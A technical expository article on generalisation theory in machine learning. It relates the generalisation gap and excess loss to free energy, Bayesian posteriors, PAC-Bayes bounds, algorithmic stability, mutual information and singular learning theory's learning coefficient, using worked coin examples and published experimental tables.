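# Generalisation and how a learned solution changes with new data: free energy, data-dependent priors, algorithmic stability and mutual information

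## What is being measured: error on new data, posteriors and free energy

Generalisation is a model's performance on data it was not trained on. A learning algorithm takes a finite set of examples and finds parameters with which the model does well on them. People then use the model on new examples from the same source. Statistical learning theory studies mathematically how far good performance on the training examples carries over to the new ones.

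Several lines of theory relate generalisation to how much the learned parameters, or a probability distribution over them, change when the training data change. One studies how a Bayesian quantity called the free energy grows. The others are PAC-Bayes bounds with data-dependent priors, algorithmic stability, and bounds on the mutual information between parameters and data. They developed partly separately, in statistics, computer science and information theory, and they do not all concern the same error.

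### The gap and the excess loss

Let S = (Z_1, …, Z_n) be a training set of n samples that come independently from one unknown distribution (the i.i.d. assumption, for "independent and identically distributed"). In image classification a sample is a picture together with its label. Write w for the parameters, which in a neural network are the weights. The loss ℓ(w, z) is a number that grows as the model with parameters w does worse on sample z. It might be 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, or it might be the log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. Two averages follow:

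- training loss: L_n(w) = (1/n) Σ_i ℓ(w, Z_i)
- expected loss: L(w) = E[ℓ(w, Z)], for a fresh sample Z

A learner can compute only the training loss. The two errors that matter here are differences:

- generalisation gap: L(w) − L_n(w)
- excess loss: L(w) − min_v L(v), where v runs over all parameters the model allows

The gap compares the loss of one parameter on two sets of data, while the excess loss compares the losses of two parameters on the same distribution. Either can be large when the other is near zero, as the table below illustrates with results from a well-known experiment. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a small version of the Inception image network, with about 1.65 million parameters, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then trained it again with every label replaced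 by a random one. The last row of the table adds a classifier that answers "cat" to every picture.

| Classifier | Training error | Test error | Gap (points) | Excess loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception, true labels | 0% | 14.25% | 14.25 | at least 3.56 |
| Inception, random labels | 0% | 90.22% | 90.22 | about 0 |
| Always "cat", true labels | 90% | 90% | 0 | at least 79.31 |

Test error here is an estimate of expected loss. Two of the excess losses are lower bounds because the best parameter for CIFAR-10 is unknown; the same architecture reached 10.69% error when Zhang and colleagues also cropped the training images at random. No classifier can beat 90% error on random labels, so the network that memorised noise has a large gap between training and test error but almost no excess loss. The "cat" classifier is useless even though it has no gap.

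Milder noise has the same effect. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) points out that if the labels are noisy enough that even the best possible classifier errs with probability q, a model that fits the training set perfectly has a gap of at least q, however much data it had. Its excess loss may still go to zero. A theory that bounds the gap and a theory that predicts the excess loss can therefore give very different numbers for the same network without contradicting each other. In their standard forms, PAC-Bayes, stability and mutual-information bounds apply to the gap, while the free-energy theory predicts an excess loss.

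This is easy to miss because papers name these quantities inconsistently. *Generalization Bounds* (Hellström, Durisi and colleagues, 2025) uses "generalization error" for the gap. *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Feldman and Vondrak, 2018) calls the gap "estimation error", the name Sterkenburg and colleagues give to the excess loss.

### Priors, posteriors and free energy

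A Bayesian learner does not settle on one parameter. It starts from a prior φ(w), a distribution over parameters fixed before the data arrive, and reweights it. If the model with parameters w gives sample z the probability p(z|w), the Bayes posterior is

p(w|S) = φ(w) p(Z_1|w) ⋯ p(Z_n|w) / p(S),

where p(S) is the integral of the numerator over all w. Parameters that gave the observed data a higher probability gain weight at the expense of the rest.

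The Gibbs posterior extends the idea to any loss:

G(w) ∝ φ(w) exp(−β n L_n(w)).

The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the data influence the Gibbs posterior. At β = 0 the posterior equals the prior, and as β grows it concentrates on the parameters with the lowest training loss. With log loss and β = 1, the exponential equals the product of probabilities above, so the Gibbs posterior is the Bayes posterior. Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, stress that the general form is practical because it requires only a loss, not a correct probabilistic model of the data.

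The free energy is minus the logarithm of the constant that normalises the posterior. At β = 1,

F_n = −log ∫ φ(w) exp(−n L_n(w)) dw,

and with log loss this equals −log p(S). It measures how surprising the whole data set is to someone who has only the model and the prior. A low value means that the prior had already put a fair amount of weight on parameters that fit.

For example, suppose a coin's probability of heads is either 0.5 or 0.8, the prior gives each value probability ½, and three tosses all come up heads. Then p(S) = ½(0.125) + ½(0.512) = 0.3185 and F_3 = 1.144 nats (natural-log units). The posterior puts weight 0.196 on the fair coin and 0.804 on the biased one.

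There are two ways to predict the next toss from this posterior. The Bayes prediction averages over the parameters,

p(z|S) = ∫ p(z|w) p(w|S) dw,

and gives heads a probability of 0.741. The Gibbs prediction draws a single parameter from the posterior and uses it alone. If heads comes up, the Bayes prediction has a log loss of 0.300, and the Gibbs prediction has 0.315 on average. The order never reverses under log loss, because minus the logarithm is a convex function (Jensen's inequality). A trained neural network, being one set of weights, looks more like the single draw.

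Two more quantities measure how distributions differ. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from Q to P is

KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[log(Q(w)/P(w))],

the average log ratio of the two under draws from Q. It is zero only if Q and P are equal, and it is not symmetric. The Bayes generalisation error is a divergence of this kind, from the true distribution of the data to the Bayes prediction; it is an excess loss as long as some parameter reproduces the true distribution.

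The mutual information between the training set S and the learned weights W is the KL divergence from their joint distribution to the one they would have if they were independent. An equivalent form is more useful here:

I(W;S) = E_S[KL(P_{W|S} ‖ P_W)].

Here P_{W|S} is the distribution of weights that the algorithm produces from S, and P_W is the average of that distribution over all possible training sets. The mutual information is zero when the weights do not depend on S. *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds* (Banerjee and Montúfar, 2021) calls P_W the oracle prior because no other fixed prior gives a smaller expected KL divergence. Computing P_W would require knowing the data distribution, which is unknown.

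### The free energy as a minimum

The free energy also has a second form, which connects it to movement away from the prior. Take any distribution Q over parameters, and let G be the posterior at β = 1, so that

log G(w) = log φ(w) − n L_n(w) + F_n.

Put this into the definition of KL(Q‖G). The term F_n does not depend on w and comes out of the average:

KL(Q‖G) = KL(Q‖φ) + E_Q[n L_n(w)] − F_n.

Rearranged, this reads

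E_Q[n L_n(w)] + KL(Q‖φ) = F_n + KL(Q‖G).

The last term is never negative and vanishes only at Q = G. Hence

F_n = min_Q { E_Q[n L_n(w)] + KL(Q‖φ) },

and the posterior is the one distribution that attains the minimum. For another inverse temperature, βn replaces n throughout, in the free energy as well.

In the coin example, the total training loss is 2.079 for the fair coin and 0.669 for the biased one. Under the posterior, the expected total loss is 0.946 and the KL divergence from the prior is 0.198, so the free energy, which is their sum, is 1.144. Keeping the prior makes the divergence zero but raises the sum to 1.374. Putting all the probability on the biased coin gives the lowest expected loss, but the divergence is then 0.693 and the sum is 1.363.

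The free energy is therefore the posterior's remaining misfit to the data plus its KL divergence from the prior. This identity is exact for every data set, whether or not the samples are i.i.d., so by itself it implies nothing about new data. A generalisation result needs a further step that uses the distribution of the samples, and the theories differ in that step.

### Why counting what a network can fit says little

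Uniform convergence is an older approach that uses neither posteriors nor properties of the algorithm. It bounds the largest generalisation gap of any parameter in the model class, so the bound covers whichever parameter the algorithm returns. The bound includes a penalty for the richness of the class. One measure of richness is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Another is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how strongly the losses on the training samples can correlate with randomly assigned signs when the parameter is chosen to maximise that correlation.

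Both penalties are useless for a class that can fit any labels. With losses between 0 and 1, the Rademacher bound that Hellström and colleagues state is the training loss plus twice the complexity, plus a term that shrinks with n. If a class of binary classifiers can produce every labelling of the sample, one of them is wrong exactly where the random sign is positive. The sign is positive for half the examples on average, so the complexity is ½ and the penalty is 1. The bound on the error rate is therefore above 1 even when the training loss is zero.

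Researchers already knew that neural networks were expressive, but the random-label experiment removed most of the hope that gradient descent, weight decay or some other part of ordinary practice confined training to a much smaller effective class. The same architecture, optimiser and hyperparameters produced both the network that generalised and the one that memorised random labels, and memorising took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, with about a million images in 1,000 classes, Zhang and colleagues reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels without retuning anything for the task. Sterkenburg and colleagues infer that the effective class was not simple, because a simple class should have had high training error on the random labels.

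The classical theorems remain true. A guarantee that covers every data distribution requires a simple class, though a rich class may still do well on the distributions people care about. But a bound that depends only on the class must hold for both the memorising network and the useful one, so it cannot distinguish 14% error from 90%.

Uniform convergence can also fail to explain generalisation outside neural networks. Feldman and Vondrak report that in convex problems with d parameters, some algorithms minimise the training loss but have a generalisation gap √d times that of stochastic gradient descent. They attribute the failure to the fact that uniform convergence doesn't account for how the returned model depends on the data. The later theories are meant to measure this dependence.

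*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) proves that, for overparameterised models, no generalisation bound is tight for every data distribution if the algorithm learns well enough. A tight bound therefore needs an assumption about where the data come from, even when the algorithm is known.

### The proposed link

A proposal from singular learning theory would tie the newer approaches together. The theory covers Bayesian learning in models where different parameters can give the same predictions, as in neural networks. Its central quantity is the learning coefficient, which multiplies log n in the free energy. According to the proposal, this coefficient links generalisation to changes in the posterior or the free energy. It also holds that the same link appears in data-dependent priors, as a penalty comparing what an algorithm learns from different selections of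 the data; in stability, as the change in the model when a sample changes; and in the information that the weights carry about the training set.

The proposal rests on the resemblance and has no proof. Some resemblance is also guaranteed. Banerjee and Montúfar write the expected gap as a difference between two losses on the same training set S: the loss of weights learned from another, independent training set, and the loss of weights learned from S itself. The expected gap is therefore an effect of the weights' dependence on the data, and any successful theory of it must track that dependence somehow. For the link to be informative, the four measures would have to be equal, bound one another, or at least rise and fall together. Whether they do depends on details that the word "change" does not specify.

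- Change of what? The free energy is a single number. PAC-Bayes and mutual-information bounds concern a distribution over weights. Stability concerns the loss of the model that comes out, which can stay put while the weights move a long way.

- Caused by which change of data? One can add a sample to the n already there, swap one for another, go from k samples to all n, or replace the whole training set with an independent one.

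- Measured how? Free energies and KL divergences come in nats, and stability comes in units of loss. Passing from one to the other usually takes an inequality, which may hold in one direction only.

- On average, or in the worst case? Hellström and colleagues distinguish bounds on the gap averaged over data and weights, bounds that average over the weights but hold with high probability over the data, and bounds for a single draw of both. An average can mislead: the gap may be negative, so, as Feldman and Vondrak note, a small expected gap does not by itself rule out a large one on the training set at hand. The worst case has the opposite defect. Uniform stability takes the maximum over all data sets, and Zhang and colleagues object that it therefore has the same value for a network trained on true labels as for one trained on random labels.

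## How free energy grows when one sample is added

When a Bayesian learner's training set gains one sample, the change in free energy can be written exactly at every sample size. The formula relates the loss on new data to how much the posterior moves. The loss is the log loss and the inverse temperature is 1, except where another loss is named.

### The increase is a prediction loss

Let S be the first n samples and z a new one. The free energy goes from −log p(S) to −log p(S, z), so

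F_{n+1} − F_n = −log [p(S, z) / p(S)] = −log p(z|S).

The ratio p(S, z)/p(S) is the Bayes prediction of z. The numerator is the integral of φ(w) p(S|w) p(z|w) over w, and φ(w) p(S|w)/p(S) is the posterior, so the ratio is the posterior average of p(z|w). The free energy therefore rises by exactly the log loss of predicting z from the first n samples. In the coin example, a fourth head raises the free energy by 0.300, from 1.144 to 1.444.

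If the new sample comes from the true distribution q, the expected increase is

E[F_{n+1} − F_n] = H + E[KL(q ‖ p(·|S))].

H is the entropy of one sample, which is the expected log loss of a predictor that knows q. The other term is the expected Bayes generalisation error. Wei and Lau (2023), in *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities*, remove the entropy by first subtracting from F_n the log loss of the true distribution on the same samples, so the expected increase is just the expected Bayes generalisation error. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, state this relation for the free energy without the subtraction, so the two sides differ by H.

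The result also needs the exact posterior. For large networks people often use a variational approximation, which replaces the posterior with the closest member of a convenient family, such as independent Gaussians. Wei and Lau point out that the relation then fails. In the models worked out so far, the approximate free energy still grows as a coefficient times log n, but the error of the approximate prediction generally has a different coefficient. For linear networks the error's coefficient can be larger or smaller than the free energy's, so a good approximate free energy does not guarantee good predictions.

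### Fitted loss plus movement

Bayes' rule for one new sample is p(w|S, z) = p(w|S) p(z|w) / p(z|S). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

−log p(z|S) = −log p(z|w) + log [p(w|S, z) / p(w|S)].

The left side does not contain w, so the right side has the same value for every w, and averaging it over any distribution of w changes nothing. Averaging over the new posterior gives

F_{n+1} − F_n = E_{p(w|S,z)}[ℓ(w, z)] + KL(p(w|S, z) ‖ p(w|S)).

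The loss on a new sample is the average loss on it after the posterior has adapted to it (the fitted loss), plus the KL divergence from the new posterior to the old one. The KL divergence measures how far the sample moved the posterior, so this equation directly links generalisation to change in the learned solution. It holds for any data set, prior and new sample, whether or not the model is correct.

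Movement may still be a small part of the total loss. For a fourth head, the loss of 0.2996 is the sum of a fitted loss of 0.2854 and a movement of 0.0142. For a tail, the loss would be 1.3514, made up of a fitted loss of 1.2621 and a movement of 0.0893. The tail's movement is about six times the head's, but most of its loss is fitted loss, because a tail has a probability of only 0.2 on the likelier coin and 0.5 on the other.

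Averaging over the old posterior instead gives the loss of the Gibbs prediction minus KL(old ‖ new). Subtracting one version from the other yields

E_old[ℓ(w, z)] − E_new[ℓ(w, z)] = KL(new ‖ old) + KL(old ‖ new).

So adding z to the training set lowers the average loss on z by the sum of the divergences in both directions. On the fourth head, the loss falls from 0.3154 to 0.2854, and the divergences are 0.0142 and 0.0158.

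### When the movement equals the excess loss

The expected increase in free energy equals entropy plus Bayes generalisation error, and it also equals fitted loss plus movement. The movement equals the generalisation error on average if the true parameter, θ, is drawn from the prior and the data then come from the model with that parameter, but the equality of the two sums does not guarantee this on its own.

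To see why, set w = θ in the equation that came from Bayes' rule:

log [p(z|θ) / p(z|S)] = log [p(θ|S, z) / p(θ|S)].

We average both sides jointly over θ, S and z. Given θ and S, the sample z follows p(·|θ), so the left side averages to the expected Bayes generalisation error. Given S and z, the parameter θ follows the new posterior, so the right side averages to the expected movement. Both averages equal the conditional mutual information I(θ; Z_{n+1} | S), which is the information the next sample gives about the true parameter once the first n are known. No prediction rule has a smaller expected KL divergence under that prior than the Bayes predictive distribution, as Han, Jana and Wu (2022) note when deriving the same identity in *Optimal prediction of Markov chains with and without spectral gap*.

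The coin shows how much the equality depends on averaging. After three heads, the expected values for the fourth toss are:

| True coin | Posterior weight | Bayes generalisation error | Expected movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair (0.5) | 0.196 | 0.1324 | 0.0518 |
| Biased (0.8) | 0.804 | 0.0095 | 0.0292 |
| Average over the posterior | | 0.0336 | 0.0336 |

The generalisation error and the movement differ for each coin, in opposite directions, and are equal only on average. Someone with one particular data source therefore can't determine the generalisation error from the movement.

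When the model is wrong, the Bayes prediction's expected excess loss over the best parameter and the posterior's expected movement can differ however much data arrives. Suppose the model assumes normal noise of variance 1 around an unknown mean with a flat prior, while the real noise has variance 4. After n samples, the expected excess loss is ½ log(1 + 1/n), or about 1/(2n), whatever the real variance. The expected movement is about 4/(2n), four times as large, because noisier samples move the posterior more.

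### Adding up the steps

The free energy starts at zero when there are no data, so F_n is the sum of the losses from predicting each sample in turn. With θ drawn from the prior, the same addition for information is the chain rule:

I(θ; S) = I(θ; Z_1) + I(θ; Z_2 | Z_1) + … + I(θ; Z_n | Z_1, …, Z_{n−1}).

The left side is the parameter information I(θ; S), which equals the expected KL divergence from the posterior to the prior. The expected free energy is I(θ; S) plus n times the average entropy of a sample. The posterior's movements add up to its final divergence from the prior only on average. When the coin lands heads three times, its posterior moves by 0.027, 0.024 and 0.019, a total of 0.070, but the divergence from the final posterior to the prior is 0.198.

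In coding theory, I(θ; S) is the Bayes redundancy. A code designed for a distribution Q uses about −log Q(S) nats to store the data, while a code designed with knowledge of θ uses −log p(S|θ). The difference, averaged over the prior and the data, is smallest when Q is the mixture p(S), and that minimum is I(θ; S). The free energy, −log p(S), is therefore the length of the data under the best code for someone who has only the model and the prior. By a theorem that Han and colleagues use throughout, the largest Bayes redundancy over all priors equals the smallest worst-case redundancy over all θ that any code can achieve.

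Much of this is old. Banerjee (2025), in *Bayesian Effective Dimension from Information Growth*, traces the expected divergence between posterior and prior to Lindley's work on the information in an experiment (1956). He credits Clarke and Barron (1990) with the growth law for regular models with d parameters,

I(θ; S) = (d/2) log n + constant + o(1),

where the constant depends on the prior and the Fisher information. Haussler and Opper studied the accumulated sum in 1997 under the name "cumulative relative entropy risk".

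Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001), in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, reach the same quantities without starting from a model. They take the entropy of n successive observations and subtract the part proportional to n. Their learning curve is the growth of the remainder from n to n + 1. It equals the extra code length needed for the next observation after seeing n observations rather than infinitely many. When the data come from a model whose parameter was drawn from a prior, this is I(θ; Z_{n+1} | S). They also simulated three chains of a billion magnetic spins each. The remainder stayed constant when the coupling between neighbours was fixed, grew logarithmically when the coupling changed every 400,000 spins, and grew as a power of n when there were many long-range couplings to learn. If the remainder grows as n^a, with a between 0 and 1, the learning curve falls as n^(a−1),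 more slowly than the 1/n of a model with finitely many parameters.

For i.i.d. samples the steps never get larger, because another sample cannot raise the expected uncertainty about the next one, while the entropy given θ stays the same. The latest step is therefore at most the average step, I(θ; S)/n. For Markov chains with k ≥ 3 states, where each observation depends on the one before, Han and colleagues prove that the worst-case prediction error is of order (k²/n) log(n/k²), although a chain has only about k² parameters. Their hard case for three states is a chain that often stays in an uninformative state for a stretch of random length, anywhere from 1 to n, before it produces useful observations. The learner therefore sometimes has very few useful observations, which adds the logarithm. The hard chain changes with n, so this result does not conflict with the chain rule, which adds up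 information under one fixed prior.

### Minimum excess risk

Log loss is special because its minimum expected value is an entropy. *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (Xu and Raginsky, 2020) extends the analysis to other losses. Each sample is an input X and a target Y, and the true parameter θ is drawn from the prior. The minimum excess risk is the lowest expected loss that any rule can reach from X and the training data, minus the lowest that any rule can reach from X and θ. Because the definition covers every rule, it gives a lower bound on the excess risk of any learner.

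For log loss this is a difference of entropies, and it equals I(θ; Y | X, S) exactly. Writing I for that quantity, their results for the other losses are:

| Loss | Minimum excess risk | Order in a smooth model with d parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | = I | d/n |
| Squared error, targets of length at most b | ≤ 2b²I | b²d/n |
| 0–1 error | ≤ √(I/2) | √(d/n) |
| Sub-Gaussian loss with parameter σ² | ≤ √(2σ²I) | σ√(d/n) |

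A sub-Gaussian loss has tails no heavier than those of a normal variable with variance σ²; every bounded loss qualifies.

Under log loss, I shrinks like d/(2n), because the steps never grow and add up to (d/2) log n plus a constant. Dividing the growth law by n gives a looser bound of about (d log n)/(2n). For a fixed true distribution in a singular model, the learning coefficient λ replaces d/2. An average over the prior may not show this, because in many singular models the true distributions with an unusually small λ have prior probability zero.

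The square roots come from converting information in nats into a bound on loss. Xu and Raginsky consider a learner that draws one parameter from the posterior and acts as if it were true. This learner's excess loss is a difference between expectations under two distributions, and the KL divergence bounds that difference only through a square root. The resulting bound can be pessimistic. For example, if θ and X determine a binary label without noise, and the possible classifiers have VC dimension d, the minimum excess risk for 0–1 error is of order d/n. The best guess is wrong with probability at most half the label's entropy in bits, and the n labels together have entropy of at most about d log n, because the classifiers can label n inputs in only polynomially many ways.

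If the inputs carry no information about θ, the sub-Gaussian bound becomes √(2σ²I(θ; S)/n). Xu and Raginsky call it an analogue of the bound on the generalisation gap that uses algorithmic information. The two are close because the mutual information between a posterior draw and the data is exactly I(θ; S) nats. But Xu and Raginsky bound excess loss instead of the generalisation gap, and their data distribution varies with θ, whereas algorithmic information is defined for a fixed data distribution.

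### Why the lowest free energy need not predict best

Banerjee uses the parameter information I(θ; S) to define the effective dimension of a Bayesian model as 2I(θ; S)/log n, which tends to d in a regular model with d parameters and a fixed prior. The effective dimension depends on the prior and need not be a whole number. For an unknown mean with unit normal noise and a normal prior with standard deviation τ, I(θ; S) = ½ log(1 + nτ²). At n = 100 the effective dimension is 1.00 for τ = 1 and 2.00 for τ = 10, though both models have one parameter. Under the wider prior, the first sample provides half of the 4.61 nats of information. The expected Bayes generalisation error on the 101st sample is almost the same under both priors, at 0.0049 nats for τ = 1 and 0.0050 nats for τ = 10.

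People often choose between models by preferring the one with the lowest free energy F_n, or equivalently the highest marginal likelihood p(S). In *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) object that F_n counts every prediction equally, including those made after seeing almost no data. A model with a diffuse prior may predict badly at first, learn quickly and end up as the better predictor, but its F_n still includes the early losses. They accept the marginal likelihood as a test of fixed hypotheses, such as rival explanations of Mercury's orbit, but argue that it measures how well the prior accounts for the data, while someone choosing a model to use cares about the posterior.

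A small case shows the reversal. A coin lands heads with probability 0.7. One model fixes the probability at 0.6 and never learns. The other starts from a uniform prior over all probabilities, so after h heads in n tosses it predicts heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2). If exactly 70% of the tosses are heads, the free energies are:

| Tosses | Fixed at 0.6 | Uniform prior | Uniform minus fixed |
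|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.325 | 7.185 | 0.861 |
| 20 | 12.649 | 13.610 | 0.960 |
| 50 | 31.623 | 32.374 | 0.751 |
| 100 | 63.247 | 63.257 | 0.011 |
| 200 | 126.493 | 124.687 | −1.806 |

At 50 tosses the fixed model has the lower free energy, and the data are about twice as probable under it. Yet its Bayes generalisation error is 0.0216 nats per toss, against 0.00014 for the uniform model. The uniform model's error is unusually low here because the record is exactly 70%, but its average over random sets of 50 tosses is still only about 0.01. On average, the uniform model starts to predict better after about 20 tosses, but its early losses keep its free energy higher until about 70.

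The example also shows that a small movement of the posterior indicates good generalisation only if the fitted loss is low too. The fixed model's posterior never moves, yet that model is the worse predictor.

The remedy that Lotfi and colleagues study is the conditional marginal likelihood, which drops the early terms and scores only the later samples:

−log p(Z_m, …, Z_n | Z_1, …, Z_{m−1}) = F_n − F_{m−1}.

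If the first ten tosses contain seven heads and are left out of the score, free energy grows over the remaining 40 by 25.189 nats for the uniform model and 25.299 for the fixed model, and this ranking agrees with how well they predict. The posterior from the early samples replaces the prior, and some PAC-Bayes bounds use part of the data in the same way. Berger and Pericchi proposed a variant in 1996 for comparing hypotheses whose priors do not integrate to one, and Fong and Holmes connected another variant to cross-validation in 2020. The score depends on the order of the samples, but one can average it over orders.

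Choosing a prior for its low free energy does not prevent overfitting. A search over enough priors can find one concentrated on a solution that fits only the training set, and the free energy will then be very low. Lotfi and colleagues showed this by having a small neural network set the prior mean of a Gaussian process (a prior over functions) and training the network to maximise the marginal likelihood. The resulting model fitted the training points but made poor, overconfident predictions elsewhere. Scoring only the later samples does not solve the problem, because the search can fit those samples instead.

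They also argue that the marginal likelihood reflects the average performance of single draws from the posterior more than that of the Bayes prediction, since the free energy is the sum of the posterior's average misfit and its divergence from the prior. This argument is less convincing because it relies on the misfit alone. With the divergence included, the total is again the sum of the losses of n Bayes predictions. The problem with the marginal likelihood is that most of those predictions come from posteriors based on less data than the one the user will rely on.

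## The learning coefficient and the singular fluctuation

The free energy is a running total of prediction losses, so its average increase with each new sample is the average loss on that sample. Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, describes this increase for a fixed true distribution as the number of samples n becomes large. The learning coefficient λ determines the excess loss. The singular fluctuation ν determines the gap between test and training loss, and the posterior's expected movement per sample also depends on ν rather than λ.

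### How many parameters fit well

Let w_0 be a parameter with the lowest expected loss, and write K(w) = L(w) − L(w_0) for the excess loss of w. Let V(ε) be the prior probability of all parameters with excess loss at most ε. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number between 1 and the number of parameters. A smaller λ means that nearly optimal parameters are more plentiful.

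In a regular model with d parameters, a single parameter vector is best, and K rises quadratically in every direction away from it. The parameter vectors with K ≤ ε fill an ellipsoid whose radii are proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2). This gives λ = d/2 and m = 1.

The model y = abx + noise behaves differently. Suppose x and the noise are standard normal, a and b have independent uniform priors on [−1, 1], and the true function is zero, so y is pure noise. Then K(a, b) = a²b²/2, which is zero exactly when a or b is zero, so the optimal parameters form a cross made of the two axes. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) also uses this cross to introduce λ.

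The volume takes two lines to compute. The condition K ≤ ε means |ab| ≤ s, with s = √(2ε). If |a| ≤ s, every b qualifies, which contributes s to the probability. If |a| is larger, only a fraction s/|a| of the values of b qualify, which contributes s log(1/s). In total,

V(ε) = √(2ε) [1 + ½ log(1/(2ε))],

so λ = ½ and m = 2. For comparison, the regular model y = ax_1 + bx_2 + noise, with two independent inputs and the same prior, has K = (a² + b²)/2 and V(ε) = πε/2, so λ = 1. At ε = 0.001 the probabilities are 0.184 and 0.0016. The singular model has over a hundred times as much prior probability near the optimum, though both models have two parameters.

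Twice λ works as a count of effective parameters, though it need not be a whole number. Murfet and colleagues consider the case where K is quadratic in d′ directions and flat in the rest, which gives λ = d′/2. *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (Kurumadani, 2024) derives λ for a class of models in which r parameters affect the log likelihood at first order and the other d − r only at order s. If those effects are linearly independent, each of the r parameters adds ½ to λ and each of the others adds 1/(2s).

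### From volume to free energy

Suppose for a moment that the training loss equalled the expected loss. Apart from the loss at the optimum, the free energy would then be minus the logarithm of ∫ φ(w) exp(−nK(w)) dw. Grouping the parameters by their excess loss turns this integral into

n ∫ exp(−nε) V(ε) dε ≈ constant × n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1).

The exponential is close to zero for parameters whose excess loss is much above 1/n, so the integral is roughly V(1/n), the prior probability of the parameters that cannot be distinguished from the best one using n samples.

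The actual training loss fluctuates around the expected loss. For a parameter with excess loss K, the total training loss exceeds that of w_0 by nK − √(nK) ξ, where ξ is a random quantity that stays of ordinary size as n grows. For the parameters that matter, nK is of order 1, so the fluctuation is too, and it changes only the bounded part of the answer:

F_n = n L_n(w_0) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O_p(1).

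The last term is a random remainder that stays bounded in probability. At n = 1000, the two logarithmic terms add up to 1.52 nats in the abx model and 6.91 nats in the regular one.

The formal definition of λ and m uses the zeta function

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw.

This integral is finite for positive z, and the function extends to the whole complex plane except for isolated poles. The poles are all negative real numbers, and the largest is −λ, with order m. In the abx model, ζ(z) = 2^(−z)/(2z + 1)². The denominator has a double zero at z = −½, so again λ = ½ and m = 2.

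For more complicated models, researchers look for coordinates in which K becomes a product of even powers, u_1^(2k_1) u_2^(2k_2) ⋯, and the prior, including the change of volume, becomes a positive function times |u_1^(h_1) u_2^(h_2) ⋯|. Then λ is the smallest (h_j + 1)/(2k_j), and m is the number of coordinates that attain it. The function a²b² already has this form, with k = 1 and h = 0 for both coordinates. For a² + b², the substitution a = u, b = uv gives u²(1 + v²) with volume factor |u|, so λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Hironaka's theorem guarantees that suitable coordinates exist for every analytic K, but finding them can be hard.

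### The excess loss per sample

The expected Bayes generalisation error is the expected increase in free energy minus the entropy. Taking the difference of the expansion at n + 1 and n suggests that

E[Bayes generalisation error] = λ/n + o(1/n).

The formula is correct, but taking differences doesn't prove it. A bounded remainder could alternate between 0 and 1, changing by 1 at every step, which is far more than λ/n. The expansion shows only that the errors add up to about λ log n, so if n times the error approaches a limit, that limit must be λ. It doesn't show that the limit exists.

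*Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (Watanabe, 2007) proves this step. The proof shows that only parameters near the optimal set matter, changes to coordinates in which K is a product of powers, and shows that n times the error converges in distribution to a function of a Gaussian process. A bound on rare large values then ensures that the expected errors also converge.

At n = 1000, the leading term λ/n predicts an error of 0.0005 nats for the abx model and 0.001 for the regular one. The abx prediction is too high, since numerical integration over the posterior gives 0.000365. Kurumadani notes that when m is above 1, the next term is −(m − 1)/(n log n). Here it equals −0.000145, which lowers the prediction to 0.000355. Relative to λ/n, this correction shrinks only as 1/log n, so even with a million samples the error is about 14% below λ/n.

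Watanabe also tested the prediction on reduced-rank regression, a linear network that multiplies its input by two matrices in turn. The network had six inputs, six outputs and H hidden units, and the true map had rank 3. The measured errors are averages over 25 training sets of 500 samples each.

| H | Parameters d | d/(2n) | λ/n | Measured Bayes generalisation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36 | 0.036 | 0.0270 | 0.0284 |
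| 4 | 48 | 0.048 | 0.0300 | 0.0308 |
| 5 | 60 | 0.060 | 0.0320 | 0.0330 |
| 6 | 72 | 0.072 | 0.0340 | 0.0350 |

Doubling the number of parameters raised the measured error by less than a quarter, and λ/n was within about 5% of the measured error in every case. For the largest network, an estimate based on the parameter count would have been twice the measured error.

### When the formulas hold

The theory assumes i.i.d. samples, a bounded parameter space and a log likelihood that is analytic in the parameters. It also places conditions on the true distribution, the prior, the inverse temperature and the sample size.

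- The true distribution should be one that the model can represent. If it is not, w_0 stands in for the truth and the errors become excess losses over w_0. The variance of the log-likelihood ratio between w_0 and a nearby w must then be at most a constant times K(w). In *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2010), this holds for any truth that is regular for the model, but only sometimes for one that is both singular and impossible to represent.

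- The prior should be positive on the optimal parameters. Jeffreys' prior, a common default built from the Fisher information, is zero at singularities. According to *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (Watanabe, 2024), it makes λ at least d/2, which removes the advantage of a singular model.

- The inverse temperature is 1. For other values of β, the coefficient of 1/n in the Bayes generalisation error is (λ − ν)/β + ν, and ν can itself depend on β.

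- The sample is large while the model and the truth stay fixed.

The last condition is demanding for a large network, because the posterior may not yet have settled near the best parameters. Watanabe divides the parameter space into regions, each with its own lowest loss L(w_k) and coefficient λ_k, and shows that

F_n = min_k { n L(w_k) + λ_k log n } + O(log log n).

A region with a worse fit and a smaller λ can therefore hold most of the posterior until n is large enough. If its best loss is 0.01 nats higher than another region's but its λ is 5 lower, the two terms balance at about 4,200 samples. Past that point the posterior jumps to the region with the better fit.

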